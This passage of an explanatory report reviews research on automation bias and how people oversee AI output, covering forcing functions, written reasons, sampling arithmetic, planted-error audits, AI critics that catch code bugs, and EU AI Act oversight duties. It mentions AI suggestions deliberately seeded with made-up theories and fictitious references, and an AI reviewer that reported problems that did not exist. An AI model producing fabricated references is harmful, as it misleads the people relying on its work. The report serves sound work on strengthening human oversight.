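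Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known early test. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

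When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced an obstacle and 49% for those with no AI. The obstacles recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all the questions, they made no clear difference to accuracy, and none of the three obstacles was clearly better than the others. The benefit was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

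Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether answering before seeing the AI's recommendation helps on its own. Trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations contained a plausible mistake, such as treating a quiet pupil as uninterested despite signs of effort. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.9 times as high for trainees who had answered first as for those who had not. For example, if 40% of trainees who had not answered first got such a scenario right, about 56% of those who had would get it right.

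People who answer before seeing the AI's advice might also keep their own wrong answers when the AI is right. Yan found no clear sign of this, but the study was too small to rule it out. If 80% of people who didn't answer first were right when given correct advice, the results would be compatible with 71% to 82% for those who did.

Other obstacles have not worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before judging the work, some people had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a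 step changed, some did both, and the rest got no prompt. People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who considered changes, but no prompted group did clearly better than the people with no prompt. Participants found the combination most helpful, so what they find helpful is a poor guide to what works.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer takes time, so it makes most sense when a person can reach a provisional answer quickly, as when a doctor notes a likely diagnosis. Before reading an AI-written brief, a lawyer can list the cases they expect to see in it, though writing a whole brief first would take too long.

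A simpler option is for the AI to flag risks without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups send the police more often when the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. When the same AI only flagged a risk, people's decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without it.

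### Do people catch more if they must give reasons?

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 students on a US data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately bad. For example, one recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and had to accept or reject each suggestion. About half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

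Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for students who didn't. They accepted 86% of the good suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. They had therefore become more discerning, not just more suspicious, and few of the other remedies have had this effect. The 65% acceptance rate is also further evidence that a general warning achieves little.

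The main cost is time. Leaving out those who accepted everything, the typical student took about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without.

Many of the students' reasons were thin. Students accepted bad suggestions with comments such as "stronger evidence", and one rejected all four as "Not really necessary". Students rejected 59% of the bad suggestions, but some did so without noticing what was wrong, so that figure is not a catch rate. Writing reasons could also become a formality if people had to do it every day. Employers could require reasons only for important decisions, and ask for something specific, such as the sentence in the source that supports the claim.

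### Do training and accountability help?

The experiment with consultants suggests that training people to use AI can make them more productive without making them better at catching its errors. Training that includes the AI's failures is more promising. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automatic adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The medical review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice.

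Making someone answerable can also help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports making one named person responsible for each check. At Butler Snow, several lawyers handled each motion, but nobody had the job of opening the cited cases.

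The named person also needs to be able to say that they couldn't confirm something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. When they could consult an AI, they almost never declined, and paying them for accuracy didn't solve the problem. A sign-off form that offers only "approved" and "rejected" makes this worse, and a third option, "could not verify", takes almost no effort to add.

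### How much should an organisation sample?

An organisation that can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose 2% of an AI's documents are wrong. The chance that all 50 documents in a sample are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the sample will contain at least one wrong document about 64% of the time.

Suppose 2% of documents contain an error, and a reviewer notices half of the errors they see. If they check a random sample of 50 documents, they have only about a 39% chance of finding at least one error, so finding none is weak evidence that the documents are fine. To raise that chance to 95%, they would need to check 299 documents. A reviewer who notices every error would need to check 149.

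Checking a random sample can estimate an error rate, but it removes few of the errors. If 20 of 1,000 documents contain errors, a sample of 50 will include one of them on average and miss the other 19. Documents that could do serious harm therefore need more than a random check. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are contracts, 900 are routine emails, and staff can check 145. A random sample would include only about 15 contracts. Staff could instead check all 100 contracts and a random 45 emails, which would still have a 60% chance of including a wrong email if 2% of the emails are wrong. This takes more time because contracts take longer to read, but the extra time goes to documents where a missed error could do serious harm.

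Organisations can also use records to check whether review is working. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital could then count how often clinicians abandoned a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

### Is a second reader worth the cost?

Two people who each catch half of the errors would together catch about 75% if their misses were independent. If they miss the same errors, the second check doubles the work without catching any more.

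*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared pairs with individuals in another flight simulation. Pairs were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated advice and to miss problems that the automation failed to report. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems.

A second reader is probably most useful if they work separately from the first and look for something different. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. A law firm could have one person look up the cited cases while another judges the argument. Asking a colleague to take another look at a draft someone has already approved is likely to add much less.

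### Can planted errors keep reviewers alert?

Airports use software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. When a screener sees one and presses a button, the software reveals that it was a test. Screeners get feedback and see threats more often than they otherwise would, and the airport learns what share they catch.

There is some evidence that this kind of practice helps. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target, so employers should also expect more false alarms.

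A law firm could do the same by adding a false citation to one draft in 20. It would need to keep a clean copy of the draft so that the false citation never reached a court if the reviewer missed it. A reviewer who reads 20 drafts a week would see one planted error a week, and after a year the firm could estimate the reviewer's catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, but it would still be worth having. Without Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, nobody would have known that so few testers would refuse it.

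### Should a second AI check first?

An AI reviewer can read every draft without getting tired. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these false problems than it did alone. Current models are much better at writing and reviewing code.

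People may stop checking because they think the AI has done it. Irons and colleagues told the group with explanations that "a different AI" would check each entry, and this group missed the most errors.

An AI reviewer can be worthwhile even if people stop reading the drafts themselves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A person working alone catches half of them and misses 10. An AI reviewer that catches 80% misses four, and a person who still reads everything might catch two of those. If the person stops reading, all four get through, which is still better than 10. But if the AI reviewer catches only 30% and the person stops reading, 14 get through. Organisations should therefore measure an AI reviewer's catch rate on their own work before letting people rely on it.

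The AI reviewer should also show the passage it found for each claim, because a person can't verify a bare verdict of "no problems found".

### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, marking students' work and helping judges research the law. These rules usually don't cover a lawyer or office worker who drafts with an ordinary chatbot.

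The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

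These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and marking, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias calls for awareness, but the experiments on warnings suggest that people can be aware of AI's faults and still follow its bad advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, because the bias also depends on where and how people use a system. It recommends that the Act's technical standards draw on research about what reduces the bias.

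### Do oversight rules legitimise bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The evidence suggested that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and don't reliably correct its mistakes or biases.

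Green argues that such rules can therefore do harm. An agency can adopt an otherwise unacceptable tool on the assumption that a person will catch its errors. When an error gets through, the blame falls on the front-line worker instead of the people who chose or built the tool. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would be able to review and reject the agency's case.

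Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that besides catching errors, a person in the process can explain a decision, take responsibility for it, treat those affected with dignity or keep things running when a system fails. A benefits officer who rarely spots a wrong calculation may still be worth having because claimants can talk to them. But this doesn't justify a policy that relies on the officer to catch wrong calculations, and Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which of these roles they want the person to fill.

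Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, test for accuracy and keep records, so in principle they can't excuse a bad system by adding a reviewer. How well this works will depend on enforcement, which has not yet begun for these rules.

A third reply is that the evidence has improved since Green wrote. Oversight sometimes fails completely, but relevant passages, written reasons and answering before seeing the AI's answer have each helped people resist wrong output in at least one experiment. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee AI, and it makes Green's proposal easier to carry out. A hospital that wants to use AI drafts could first test its staff on drafts with planted errors, under normal time pressure, and refuse to rely on their review if they miss two-thirds of the errors.
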